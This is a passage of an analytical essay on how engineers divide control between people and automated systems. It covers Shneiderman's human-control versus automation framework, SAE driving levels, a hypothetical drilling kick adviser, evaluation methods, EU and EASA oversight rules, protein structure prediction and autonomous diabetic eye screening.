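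Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the scale, but says they still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had also explored intermediate levels, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved and aware of events. Shneiderman's criticism better fits people who treated each higher level on the scale as an improvement.

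### The driving levels

Most people now meet levels of automation through cars. SAE International, an engineering organisation that publishes vehicle standards, defines six of them. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), bases the levels on who performs the driving task and who takes over when the system cannot continue. ISO/SAE's joint edition is due for revision, but the levels at present are:

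| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2: partial | System, under the person's supervision | Person | Person |
| 3: conditional | System, within its operating domain | System | Person, when the system asks |
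| 4: high | System, within its operating domain | System | System |
| 5: full | System, everywhere a person could drive | System | System |

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The levels cover only systems that provide sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking and stability control have no level because they act only briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged.

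Shneiderman accuses SAE of adopting an unnecessary trade-off between automation and control. However, the 2018 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* sets out to describe systems and clarify the driver's role without recommending any level. The Greek motoring site Autotypos, in *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, likewise explains the levels with most emphasis on what the person still has to do. That descriptive purpose is a good defence of the definitions, but it does less to stop carmakers and journalists from treating Level 5 as the best level.

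Another weakness of the driving levels, which Shneiderman does not stress, is that SAE defines them by each party's expected role. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels therefore describe the human's assigned responsibility for oversight rather than their practical ability to control the car.

*Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), an article on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, reports that a United Nations meeting in January 2026 adopted rules allowing driver-assistance systems to start some manoeuvres, such as overtaking, without separate approval. The driver directs less of what the car does, but the systems remain at Level 2 and the driver remains responsible for any accident they cause.

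### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman puts human control and computer automation on separate axes, so a design can be high or low on each. He rejects the assumption that designers must choose a point on a single line between the two. He admits that his own textbook repeated that assumption.

A phone camera is one of his examples of a design that is high on both. It adjusts the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer sees a preview, frames the picture and chooses when to take it. The photographer no longer sets the aperture but has more control over the picture. For example, if the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can correct the focus by touching the person's face on the screen.

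Simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps have low automation and low human control. Shneiderman puts land mines in this quadrant too. A mine does one fixed thing, and whoever laid it cannot control who steps on it.

High automation with low human control suits tasks that need rapid action, such as inflating an airbag or correcting a heartbeat with a pacemaker. It also suits tasks that engineers understand well and can predict, such as changing gear in an automatic car.

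High human control with low automation suits activities that people do for mastery or enjoyment. Shneiderman gives the examples of playing the piano, cycling, baking and playing with children. A machine that played the piano perfectly would not help someone who wanted to learn to play.

The quadrant with high automation and high human control is for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. Shneiderman considers this the research frontier. He advises designers to show users the current state of the system, let them act in small, reversible steps, and report progress and completion. He expects the machine to take over more control as conditions become standardised, as they have in lift shafts.

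Shneiderman illustrates the quadrants with four designs for a device that gives morphine to a patient in pain. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, with little control and little automation. A more automated device varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and data from body sensors, but no sensor can assess how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives high control with little automation. It needs a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total dose over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains the limits to the patient. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these devices.

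The preferred design may well be the safest, but it arguably gives the patient less control over the dose than the simple trigger. Much of the control it adds belongs to the staff in the centre. A single axis labelled "human control" does not show who has that control.

### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks danger zones at two edges of his diagram, one of them for excessive automation. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had not been trained to override an automatic system that the manual did not mention. Such designs break a rule in the engineering reference PetroWiki that automation should never act or fail silently.

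In the quadrant of high automation and low human control, Shneiderman sees danger only at the far edge, where designers assume that the automation cannot fail and give people no way to notice or correct a failure. He approves of airbags and pacemakers, which are also in that quadrant. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) misreads him as objecting to the whole quadrant.

The other danger is excessive human control, which leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman regards these mistakes as design failures. His main remedy is the interlock, which blocks an action unless a set condition holds. Pilots can engage reverse thrust on some jet engines only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F (about 315°C), and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Software can similarly reject values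 outside a permitted range.

Interlocks remove very little control that anyone would want, since no pilot has a good reason to reverse the engines in mid-flight. They resemble the override, which is the only safe form of collaboration under Peng and colleagues' theorem. But an interlock is only as reliable as its sensor. If the sensor wrongly indicated that a plane was still in the air, the crew would lose reverse thrust when they needed it on the runway. A designer therefore has to ask what happens if the interlock wrongly blocks an action, and whether the person can release it.

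### Criteria for dividing control

Shneiderman's examples suggest four practical criteria, although he does not set them out as a procedure. One is the time available to intervene. A person can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and brake travels 46 metres before the brakes begin to work, and one who needs five seconds travels 153 metres. If a person needs more time to respond than the situation allows, an override button gives them no real control, and the engineers have to decide in advance what the machine will do.

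Machines can operate well without human control only if conditions are predictable. A lift operates in much the same conditions on every trip, but a car may encounter a snow-covered road, a construction zone or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Shneiderman lists all three as special cases that still call for human control.

A person can still exercise control after a machine makes an error if the error is reversible, unlike a fatal dose of morphine. For example, when automated trading makes share prices collapse within minutes, market managers with good records can often repair the damage, even though they could not have intervened at the time.

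The remaining criterion is the value of human judgement or mastery. Judgement is valuable when the person has information that the machine lacks, as a patient does about pain. Mastery may be valuable for its own sake, as in piano playing. It may also be valuable because people will need the skill if the machine fails, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation".

The criteria can conflict. An emergency may be too fast for a person, too unusual for the machine and impossible to reverse, in which case no division of control is good. Engineers then have to change the task, for example by making the vehicle slower or restricting its operating domain.

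### Three vehicles

| | Anti-lock brakes | Adaptive cruise control | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Too short for a person | Often long enough, if the driver is watching | Too short in moving traffic, ample once the car has stopped |
| Predictability | High | High on a clear motorway, lower in heavy traffic | High on ordinary trips, low at an accident or roadworks |
| Reversibility | The system can correct each adjustment at once | The driver can correct the speed, but not a collision | A wrong turn is reversible, a collision is not |
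| Value of human judgement | When to brake and where to steer | What speed is suitable and what the sensors have missed | Where to go, where the service may run and what to do in unusual situations |

Anti-lock brakes are the easiest case. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake much faster than a driver could, and the physics is well understood. All four criteria favour letting the machine control brake pressure while the driver decides when to brake and where to steer. A car with locked wheels does not respond to steering, so preventing lock-up gives the driver more control over the car.

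With adaptive cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and the system accelerates or brakes to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver still steers, watches the road and intervenes when necessary. Giving the driver the final say makes sense if the driver can react in 1.5 seconds, but perhaps not if the reaction takes five. Whether the driver can react in time depends on what the driver is doing as well as on the road, so designers cannot determine this from the specification alone.

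A driverless taxi divides control among more people. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*), so no passenger has to take over within the operating domain. The passenger chooses the destination, and the company decides where and in what weather the cars may run, with regulators' approval where the law requires it.

Remote staff can help when a car meets something it cannot handle. They may give the car information or advice while it continues to do the driving, which is called remote assistance, or operate it themselves from a distance, which is called remote driving. An assistant has time to advise a car stopped at a blocked road, but not one about to hit a cyclist. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair said that adding the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" was one of the more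 important changes in that year's edition. In August 2026, an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026), published guidance on how to train and assess remote assistants and design their displays.

The four criteria support this arrangement on most trips, and *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study that found a lower crash rate than for human drivers. The arrangement does not fit Shneiderman's expectations very well. In 2020, he judged that self-driving cars had inadequate human control, and he thought that carrying passengers safely while they read or slept might not be possible within the next decade. Waymo's first driverless taxi service began that same year, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Shneiderman was right that such cars would not soon work everywhere, since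 no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. He also proposed regional centres that would supervise thousands of cars and change their speeds to suit the weather, which remote assistance partly achieves.

### Can both be high when seconds matter?

Shneiderman groups anti-lock brakes with airbags as systems that leave no time for human control, but later in the same paper he lists anti-lock brakes as an example of high automation combined with high human control. Both classifications are defensible because they concern different decisions. During a skid, the driver has almost no control over brake pressure but a good deal over the direction of the car.

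For any single decision, there is a real trade-off between human control and automation, although Shneiderman rejects it. If a machine has to act within a tenth of a second, nobody has time to approve the action. His argument holds for whole systems, because automating the fast decisions can give a person more influence over the slower ones. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes single decisions, so the two approaches are less opposed than Shneiderman suggests.

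This way of reconciling them works only when the person still has a slower decision to make that affects the result, as steering does in a skid. An airbag's user has no such decision to make in a crash, and a fighter pilot with two seconds to respond to a missile may have none either. In such cases, human control depends on what people decided beforehand, when they designed and tested the system and chose where to use it.

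### How would anyone measure control?

Shneiderman acknowledges that the axes have no units and calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to particular tasks. Without them, placing a system on the diagram is a matter of judgement. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control. Shneiderman describes spell-checking as carefully designed to preserve the user's control. His description seems better, since the writer can ignore every correction.

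Testers could measure human control, defined as a practical ability, by introducing 100 faults into a realistic simulation and counting how many the user corrects in time. If users noticed 80 of the faults, acted on 60 before any harm occurred and chose the right action for 45, the system would score 45%. Two systems with the same buttons could score very differently if one gave clearer or earlier warnings.

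A test like this measures how well people can correct a system. To measure how well they can direct it, testers would also need to record how often the system did what its users wanted. The score would apply only to the people and conditions tested. A rested test pilot might correct 45 faults and a tired airline crew far fewer, so it would be a mistake to report a single figure for the system.

### Settings and actions

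People increasingly control machines through settings. A resident sets a thermostat, which then controls when the boiler runs. A hospital that sets the penalty for consulting a radiologist in a deferral system may change how the system handles thousands of cases without looking at any of them. Shneiderman counts a well-designed thermostat as a case of high human control, which is reasonable in a house because the resident can see the temperature, hear the heating come on, and change the setting long before anyone is harmed.

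His example of the land mine shows why a setting does not always give the user enough control. Somebody chose where to put the mine and when to arm it, yet he classes it as having low human control. Unlike the thermostat's user, the mine's user cannot see what it is about to do or change the setting in time, and the result is irreversible. A setting gives the user control over the machine's actions only while the user can roughly foresee what the machine will do and can still change the setting before serious harm occurs.

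By this standard, a driver who sets a cruising speed controls the car's acceleration fairly well, while a taxi passenger who enters a destination has no control over how the car avoids a pedestrian. Many industrial operators fall between these two. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Their settings might be enough for months of normal running but quite inadequate when something unusual happened.

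### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman insists that computers are tools, and that designers who think of them as teammates or partners will build worse systems. In his view, people should coordinate with other people and use computers to reduce their workload and improve their performance. He is partly concerned about responsibility. If a surgeon uses a faulty tool, both the surgeon and the company that made it can be asked to explain themselves, but blaming "the team" for an error leaves it unclear who should answer.

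Shneiderman cites *Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, as an example of the view he rejects, but the two sides agree on much of what a good interface should do. *Coactive Design* starts from the interdependence of a person and a robot doing a job together. Each needs to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. Shneiderman asks for nearly the same things when he calls for systems that are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". He also quotes Bradshaw with approval on the myths of autonomy.

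They differ more over whether the machine should also monitor and respond to the person. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, argues that older machines waited for instructions, while AI systems can sense a user's condition and intentions and act without being told to. His framework of "joint cognitive systems" treats the person and the AI as two agents that each perceive a situation, interpret it and predict what will happen. Designers would then try to improve their joint performance. Xu cites a 2021 US National Academies report in support of research on such collaboration.

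Shneiderman could answer that tools already take some initiative. Automatic emergency braking, for example, acts without instructions but can still be considered a tool. Xu also concedes that current AI falls short of the standard for an effective collaborator, which weakens the case for designing it as one now. However, the experiments on deferral show that modelling the person can be useful, for instance by detecting that a radiologist's accuracy falls during the morning. A designer focused only on improving the radiologist's tools might never look for this pattern.

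In practice, the disagreement is about who has authority. Shneiderman worries that describing people and AI as teams could lead to a loss of human control, and Xu relies on his condition that humans keep final authority to prevent this. That condition is adequate for a writer who has time to reject an AI's draft, but it does not help a driver who has half a second to overrule a car, whether the designers call the car a tool or a teammate.

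## How each agenda specifies, tests and approves a system

After deciding how to divide control, a team must still write a specification, test the system against it and persuade someone to approve it. Task-focused and human-centred teams collect different evidence in this process, as a hypothetical AI adviser for an offshore drilling rig illustrates.

During drilling, the crew pumps a heavy fluid called mud down the drill pipe and back up the well. Its weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure in the well falls too low, oil or gas flows in. Drillers call this a kick, and it can become a blowout if the crew fails to control it. The adviser would analyse pressures, mud flow and the level in the mud tanks, warn the driller of a kick and recommend a response, such as closing the well.

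### From dataset to release

A task-focused team would start with measurements from past wells, in which specialists had marked the start of each kick. The team would choose a metric, such as the share of kicks the model detects within two minutes, and set a limit on false alarms. It would train the model on most of the wells and keep the others for a held-out test, a test on data not used in training. It should hold out whole wells, because if minutes from the same well appeared in both sets, the test cases would closely resemble the training cases and the score would be too high.

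The rarity of kicks limits what this test can prove. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the oil company Equinor, note in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that incident data are scarce, although data on normal operation are plentiful. If the held-out wells contained 20 kicks and the model detected them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

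The team would then define the operating domain, which might cover certain types of well, sensor and mud, and release the adviser if it met the thresholds there. After release, the team would watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the training data.

An adviser could pass all of this and still be a poor one. Suppose it detects 95% of kicks and gives a false alarm in one minute out of every thousand, or about 1.4 times a day. If a real kick occurs once in 60 days, the driller will see roughly 90 false alarms for every kick the model detects, and may reasonably stop hurrying to check. The team could raise the model's alarm threshold, but the model would then miss more kicks or detect them later. The team's data would not show how high to set the threshold, because that depends on how drillers respond to repeated false alarms.

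Ringstad and colleagues consider this a general weakness of current AI risk assessment. They argue that assessors tend to validate the model in isolation and ignore the routines in which a company will use it. For example, the operators' skills may decline, or nobody may be sure who is responsible for acting on a warning.

### From the drillers' work to redesign

A human-centred team would begin by studying the work in the driller's cabin. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) recommend safety-critical task analysis, which identifies what people need to know and what could go wrong at each step of a job. Designers can then base the displays, procedures and responsibilities on this analysis. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) draw on two drilling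 automation projects and also stress the need to understand the work.

The study might show that tank levels also change when the crew moves mud, or that the driller is often on the radio when a warning would appear. It might well show that the control room already has too many alarms. Johnsen and Park report that the Norwegian regulator audited offshore alarm systems in 2021 and 2022 and criticised all but one installation.

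The team can test a display before any model exists by having an engineer in another room choose its warnings. Once there is a working prototype, drillers would handle simulated kicks with and without it. The team would measure how long drillers take to close the well after a kick starts, how many times they close it unnecessarily, and their workload. Some of the advice should be wrong, to test whether drillers notice. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, describes research at the institute NORCE that suggests suitable scenarios. In one, an autonomous system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the drillers cannot see enough of what it is doing to intervene in time.

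Drillers would then be trained on the system and use it on a rig, with a log of incidents and near misses. Johnsen and Park rank remedies by the hierarchy of controls, a scheme from occupational safety that puts removing the hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering changes, then procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. If the log showed that drillers kept misreading a warning, the team should therefore change the display before ordering more training.

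Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that a system made up of people, technology and an organisation is never complete, and that its users should take part in changing it. This is sensible, but it makes approval harder, because each change takes the system further from the one that drillers tried. Ringstad and colleagues raise a similar problem with models that continue to learn in use, and call for qualification throughout a system's life.

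The human-centred approach can also miss problems. Twenty-four drillers who each handled eight kicks would produce 192 responses, too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand cases. People in a simulator also expect something to happen. A team that starts from the driller's present job may never ask whether the well should close automatically. Ringstad and colleagues criticise many proposals for relying too heavily on operators as the ultimate barrier and assuming that human oversight is possible.

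Herrmann accepts that an organisation may choose less reliable AI if people compensate for its weaknesses under strict oversight. For a kick adviser, skipping the held-out test for that reason would be dangerous. A sensible company would use both routes and run the held-out test first, because it takes few resources and avoids wasting drillers' time on a model that fails it.

### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

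Shneiderman's 15 recommendations for making systems "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy" cover much of what a company would have to do beyond these tests. Five are about engineering practice, five are about a safety culture in which staff report problems and managers act on them, and five are about independent oversight.

Of these, the audit trail, or in his words "a flight data recorder for every robot", would change an engineer's work the most. The drilling team would have to record the sensor readings, the model version, its advice and the driller's response, all timed by the same clock. Without the driller's response, an investigator could not tell whether the driller missed a warning or saw and rejected it. Engineers would have to design this record at the start, because they cannot later recover data that the system did not store.

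Shneiderman also wants teams to test models on many benchmark tasks and collect different datasets for each context, so results from one oilfield would not be enough to approve the adviser for another. For explainable interfaces, he prefers displays that users can explore over ones that only explain each warning. Such a display might let a driller change an assumed mud weight and see whether the warning persists. This could prevent confusion, though a driller would have little time to explore the display during a kick.

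At the management level, near-miss reports and monthly review meetings would affect engineers most, since they would have to account for events that harmed nobody. Among the external bodies, insurers could have a direct influence by refusing to cover systems without audit trails. Accounting firms could audit AI projects much as they audit financial statements.

Shneiderman reports that critics say most software teams cannot afford these practices, and that sceptics expect managers to abandon them under pressure from budgets and deadlines. He replies that the savings from fewer failures will cover the cost, which is plausible for an oil rig but less so for a film recommender. He presents his 15 recommendations as a basis for discussion that could lead to validated practices, so a company that adopted them all would still need evidence that its own system was safe.

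### Requirements in practice

Human-centred aims affect a product only if somebody turns them into requirements. In *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) drew up a list of human-centred aspects by comparing industry guidelines, including those of Google, Microsoft and Apple, with the research literature. They then surveyed 29 professionals, most of whom agreed that requirements should address every aspect on the list. Most also wrote their requirements in Microsoft Office or UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that most current tools are poorly suited to AI.

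The survey had only 29 participants, so it is weak evidence about the industry, and it is easier to agree that requirements should cover something than to write them. The literature review may be more informative. Ahmad and colleagues judged only 12 of its 43 studies relevant enough to compare with the guidelines. The review also found that engineers have trouble defining even basic terms, such as what counts as a pedestrian for a self-driving car, and often write requirements too vague to test.

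A requirement such as "The adviser shall help the driller understand the situation" is hard to test. A testable version might read, "In simulator trials, 90% of drillers shall identify within one minute which measurement caused the warning." Writing it requires knowledge of both the driller's job and the model. Ahmad and colleagues left interface design out of their comparison, so their list omits much of what a drilling team would need to specify.

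### Scoring the model or the pair

Most published AI benchmarks, like the held-out test, score a model with nobody using it. In the position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests are often more realistic, can measure helpfulness and interpretability directly, and would steer developers towards augmenting people instead of replacing them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that the usual focus on superhuman performance by machines alone is misdirecting development.

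A model benchmark can show how often a model is right on cases like those in the test, and which of two models is better on the same cases. With enough data, it can also reveal fairly rare faults. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without it. A computer may run these in minutes and can repeat the test after every update.

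A centaur evaluation can show whether people do better with the model than without it, and can also reveal effects that accuracy scores don't measure. *UpBench* (2025), which presents a benchmark of work from the labour market, cites research by Honeycutt and colleagues which found that giving feedback on a system could reduce people's trust in it even as its accuracy improved.

Testing how drillers perform with the adviser takes much more time. Suppose that drillers respond correctly to 80% of simulated kicks without the adviser, and the team hopes for 90% with it. The team needs about 200 responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At half an hour per kick, that is 200 hours in a simulator, and more if each driller contributes several responses, because those are not independent. After a major update to the model, the team may have to repeat the whole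 test with drillers who do not remember the scenarios. If the result is bad, the team will still not know whether the problem lies in the model, the display or the training.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with such evaluation but think they can be overcome. So far, the case for centaur evaluations rests mostly on argument. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt and Brynjolfsson work, says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

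Joint scores would not necessarily favour augmentation, because a developer could raise them by building a model that needed no help. If the pair is right on 95% of cases and the model alone is also right on 95%, the person has not improved accuracy. To show complementarity, testers have to score the person alone, the model alone and the pair.

Results from real use can support either kind of test. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian research programme on drilling, reports that crews have used one automated system on more than 1,000 North Sea wells over about ten years. The rate of technical sidetracks, in which the crew must drill a new path around a problem, was 9% on those wells instead of 30%. This figure reflects the combined work of crews and software, which is what an oil company cares about. But NORCE, which commercialised the system, has an interest in the result, and the wells may have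 differed in other ways.

### How regulators write people into approval

Regulators can approve a system that makes decisions without human involvement, as the United States has done for software that diagnoses an eye disease. By contrast, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act generally requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

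An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives companies more time to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act may be of little use for the drilling adviser. Ringstad and colleagues argue that the Act's idea of risk concerns threats to social and human values, and does not match the one engineers use to prevent fires, explosions and spills.

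Aviation regulators are adapting the Act's requirements to their own industry. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the person using it. The drilling examples in the table are analogies, since EASA does not regulate rigs.

| EASA level | Relationship with the user | Drilling equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Software sorts old drilling reports |
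| 1 | AI assists a person's analysis or decision | The adviser warns of a kick and recommends closing the well |
| 2 | AI decides or acts under human oversight | The system closes the well while the driller supervises |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system controls the well with nobody at the controls |

EASA published its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 14. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to operations in which the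 human user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. This is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to claim that a person checks everything, and required oversight often fails in practice. EASA seems aware of this danger, as it warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

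Norwegian offshore rules require companies to establish and maintain safety barriers across the whole installation. These barriers are the equipment and human tasks that prevent an accident or limit its effects. Ringstad and colleagues propose assessing AI by its role in them. An AI adviser supports a human task, but if the company later lets it close the well, it becomes a technical barrier and needs stronger evidence. Technical barriers should also be as independent of one another as practicable. If the adviser and the ordinary kick alarm used the same flow sensor, one fault could disable both, and a held-out test or simulator trial might not reveal this.

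Johnsen and Park add that the Norwegian regulations call for ISO 11064, a standard for designing control centres around the people who work in them. They cite a British study in which rules requiring attention to human factors had a lasting effect on companies' willingness to consider those factors. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* warns that automation can turn drillers into supervisors who are less aware of what is happening. It recommends clear information about the system's state and support for switching between automatic and manual control.

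### Human oversight and meaningful human control

Johnsen and Park contrast the Act's "human oversight" with "meaningful human control", a term that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They summarise oversight as designing a system so that people can monitor it and intervene. They define meaningful human control as the ability of a whole system of people, technology and organisation to be under human control to avoid accidents, given what people can and cannot do. This definition therefore covers staffing, night shifts, alarms and training as well as the software.

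Proponents of meaningful human control consider it more useful than human oversight because they say it ensures that organisations design for control. No definition can ensure that, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires oversight to be effective, so the two concepts are closer than the contrast implies. The Act's version is broader in one respect, since it covers fundamental rights as well as safety. Still, applying meaningful human control leads an approving authority to ask how long a person needs to exercise that control, which it might otherwise overlook.

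Johnsen and Park use a guideline of ten minutes per high-priority alarm, taken from an industry guide to alarm systems. In exceptional cases they allow a minimum of two minutes, which they say is how long the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do before landing on the Hudson River. One guideline and one emergency are weak evidence for a general limit, and a trained driller might respond faster to a familiar kick. But if the adviser gave only 90 seconds' warning, the company would need simulator trials to show that drillers could respond in that time.

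If they could not, the company would have to change the design. Havtil describes Safe Mode Management, an option from NORCE's research. When something unexpected happens, the system enters a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This gives the operator time to assess the situation. If a well is already taking in gas, the safe state may be a closed well. The machine then has to make the most urgent decision, and the driller decides what to do next.

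## Where designing without a human role works

Task-focused design tends to work when four conditions hold. Engineers can measure success on the task. The operating domain is narrow enough for tests to cover. Errors are noticed before they do serious harm, or do little enough harm to tolerate. Finally, a person would be too slow to help, as with airbags and pacemakers, or would add nothing. This approach might suit a system that closes a well in an emergency.

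The condition about the person follows from the deferral objective. If the person's chance of being right never exceeds the machine's by enough to outweigh the penalty for asking, the best routing rule leaves every case to the machine, and the formula reduces to the task-focused objective. The calculation also includes speed, because an answer that comes too late counts as wrong. The other conditions determine how well engineers can know the machine's accuracy and how serious its remaining mistakes will be.

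### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can find this shape by X-ray crystallography, which uses the way a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays, or by cryo-electron microscopy, which combines many images of frozen molecules. Both methods take skill and time, so a program that predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence could save much of the work.

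Since 1994, such programs have had an unusually good test in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet released. The organisers publish the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, this could bias predictions towards the known answer even when researchers were careful.

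A common score is the global distance test. The assessor lays the prediction over the experimental structure and counts the amino acids that lie close to their true positions:

score = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 96% and 100% at the four distances scores 84. Calculating the score does not require knowing how a biologist will use the structure.

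DeepMind's AlphaFold programs made large gains in the 2018 and 2020 contests. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* credits AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, with largely solving the problem for single protein chains, often with accuracy comparable to that of experiments. The assessment of protein–ligand predictions describes the problem more cautiously, as "at least partly solved".

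Research has since moved to harder targets. The 2024 contest, CASP16, received more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups. It included RNA, complexes of several molecules, and the binding of drug-like molecules to proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that AlphaFold3 and several rivals can now model nucleic acids, ions and small molecules as well as proteins.

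Progress on proteins themselves has been slower. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found that AlphaFold3 was slightly better than AlphaFold2 at predicting protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 generated a very large number of candidate structures. In the official ranking, AlphaFold3's automatic server did better than AlphaFold2 on easier targets but not on harder ones. Elofsson's own group still intervened by hand for large targets and small molecules, so experts may have something to add in these cases.

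Success is also harder to measure there. For two of the 101 targets in CASP16, laboratories had only indirect data on a molecule that moves between several shapes. The assessors had no atomic coordinates to compare, so they could not use an ordinary distance score. A biologist who predicts the shape of a protein that no laboratory has studied cannot calculate a score either. A wrong prediction will usually waste some laboratory time, but an experiment can expose it before anyone relies on it to treat a patient.

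### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which lets an ordinary clinic screen patients without an eye specialist.

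A member of the clinic's staff photographs each retina twice. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the four photographs are clear and show the right area. If they are still inadequate after three attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. A second algorithm then uses a separate detector for each typical sign of the disease, such as bleeding or fatty deposits, and combines the findings into a single result. The patient should see a specialist if the system detects more than mild disease, and otherwise should be tested again in 12 months.

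The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten American primary care clinics in 2017. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the system's results. Abràmoff and colleagues could compare the two for 819 people:

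| | System detected disease | System did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, according to the experts | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease, or only mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The system therefore detected 87.4% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others (its specificity). The official figures, from a statistical model that also adjusted for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients, are 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty due to chance, run from 81.8% to 91.2% for sensitivity and from 88.3% to 92.7% for specificity. Both official figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%. The formal test was easier to pass, because the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

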